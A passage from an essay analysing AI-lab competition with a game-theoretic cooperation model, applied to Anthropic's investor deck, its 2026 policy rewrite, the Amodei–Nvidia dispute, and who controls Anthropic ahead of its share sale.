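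where p is its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate. The payoffs are a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely when companies trust each other (high p), gain a lot from mutual restraint (high a), lose little if they are let down (high b), gain little by cheating (low c), and suffer if everyone cheats (low d).

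Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 2 if only the company is careful, 8 if only the rival is careful, and 4 if neither is. The company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Now suppose that whoever falls behind stays behind, so that being careful alone is worth −6. The company then needs to be more than 83% sure that its rival will be careful. If permanent victory also raises the payoff for being careless alone from 8 to 12, the company does better by being careless, even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

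The deck's prediction therefore pushes two of the five factors in the wrong direction. Askell and colleagues didn't assume there would be such a prize. They pointed out that later entrants to a market often do better because they can learn from the leader's research, and that AI might be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no final winner. They also recommended correcting false beliefs that make companies' interests look more opposed than they are. The models released in 2025 and 2026 suggest that competitors can catch up with the leader. If so, the deck worked slightly against that recommendation by telling investors the opposite, although few competitors would have needed Anthropic's slides to think of it.

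The two models differ on openness. In the first, teams that learn about each other's capabilities usually take more risks. In the second, a company that shows it is behaving responsibly earns trust, and that trust can become mutual. Companies could follow both models' advice by disclosing their precautions but not their capabilities, but a useful risk report has to explain what an AI system can do. The second model also points to a drawback of the 2026 rewrite that Anthropic's explanation leaves out. By withdrawing a promise that its staff had described as binding, Anthropic gave competitors and governments a reason to lower p the next time it makes one.

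### Who would control the winner?

A safe race could still end badly if it left one company, or three, with power that nobody could challenge. Askell and colleagues noted that in a very fast race the leader might get far enough ahead in strategically important areas to undermine its competitors. If that leader's AI could "automate large portions of the economy", the company would have much more than ordinary market power.

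Amodei denies wanting such a position. In July 2025 the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz asked him about a charge associated with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he had never said anything like it, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Anthropic added that Amodei had argued for a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

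Nvidia answered that Anthropic was lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source", meaning rules that protect established companies from developers who give their models away. Nvidia has its own reasons to say this, since it sells chips to almost everyone and opposes the export controls that Anthropic supports. Anthropic's current policy recommends sparing small developers unnecessary paperwork, and no public evidence contradicts Amodei's denial.

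But his denial is about what he wants, so it doesn't answer the deck's prediction. If a few companies do become impossible to catch, their leaders will hold that power whether or not they sought it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this kind of objection to Amodei's call for a slower pace. He agreed that commercial competition could drive a race to the bottom and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he asked why the industry should police itself, and why anyone should trust Amodei to set the pace when his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

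Amodei can reply that he is asking for legislation that would give others part of the decision. Until it exists, insiders largely control Anthropic. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) that a trust whose members may not directly hold Anthropic stock elects most of the board, while a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release could still do so after Anthropic missed a revenue target.

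Anthropic's own policy recommends a stricter safeguard for the whole industry: once AI can dramatically accelerate research, a developer should be able to show that no insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing this alone.
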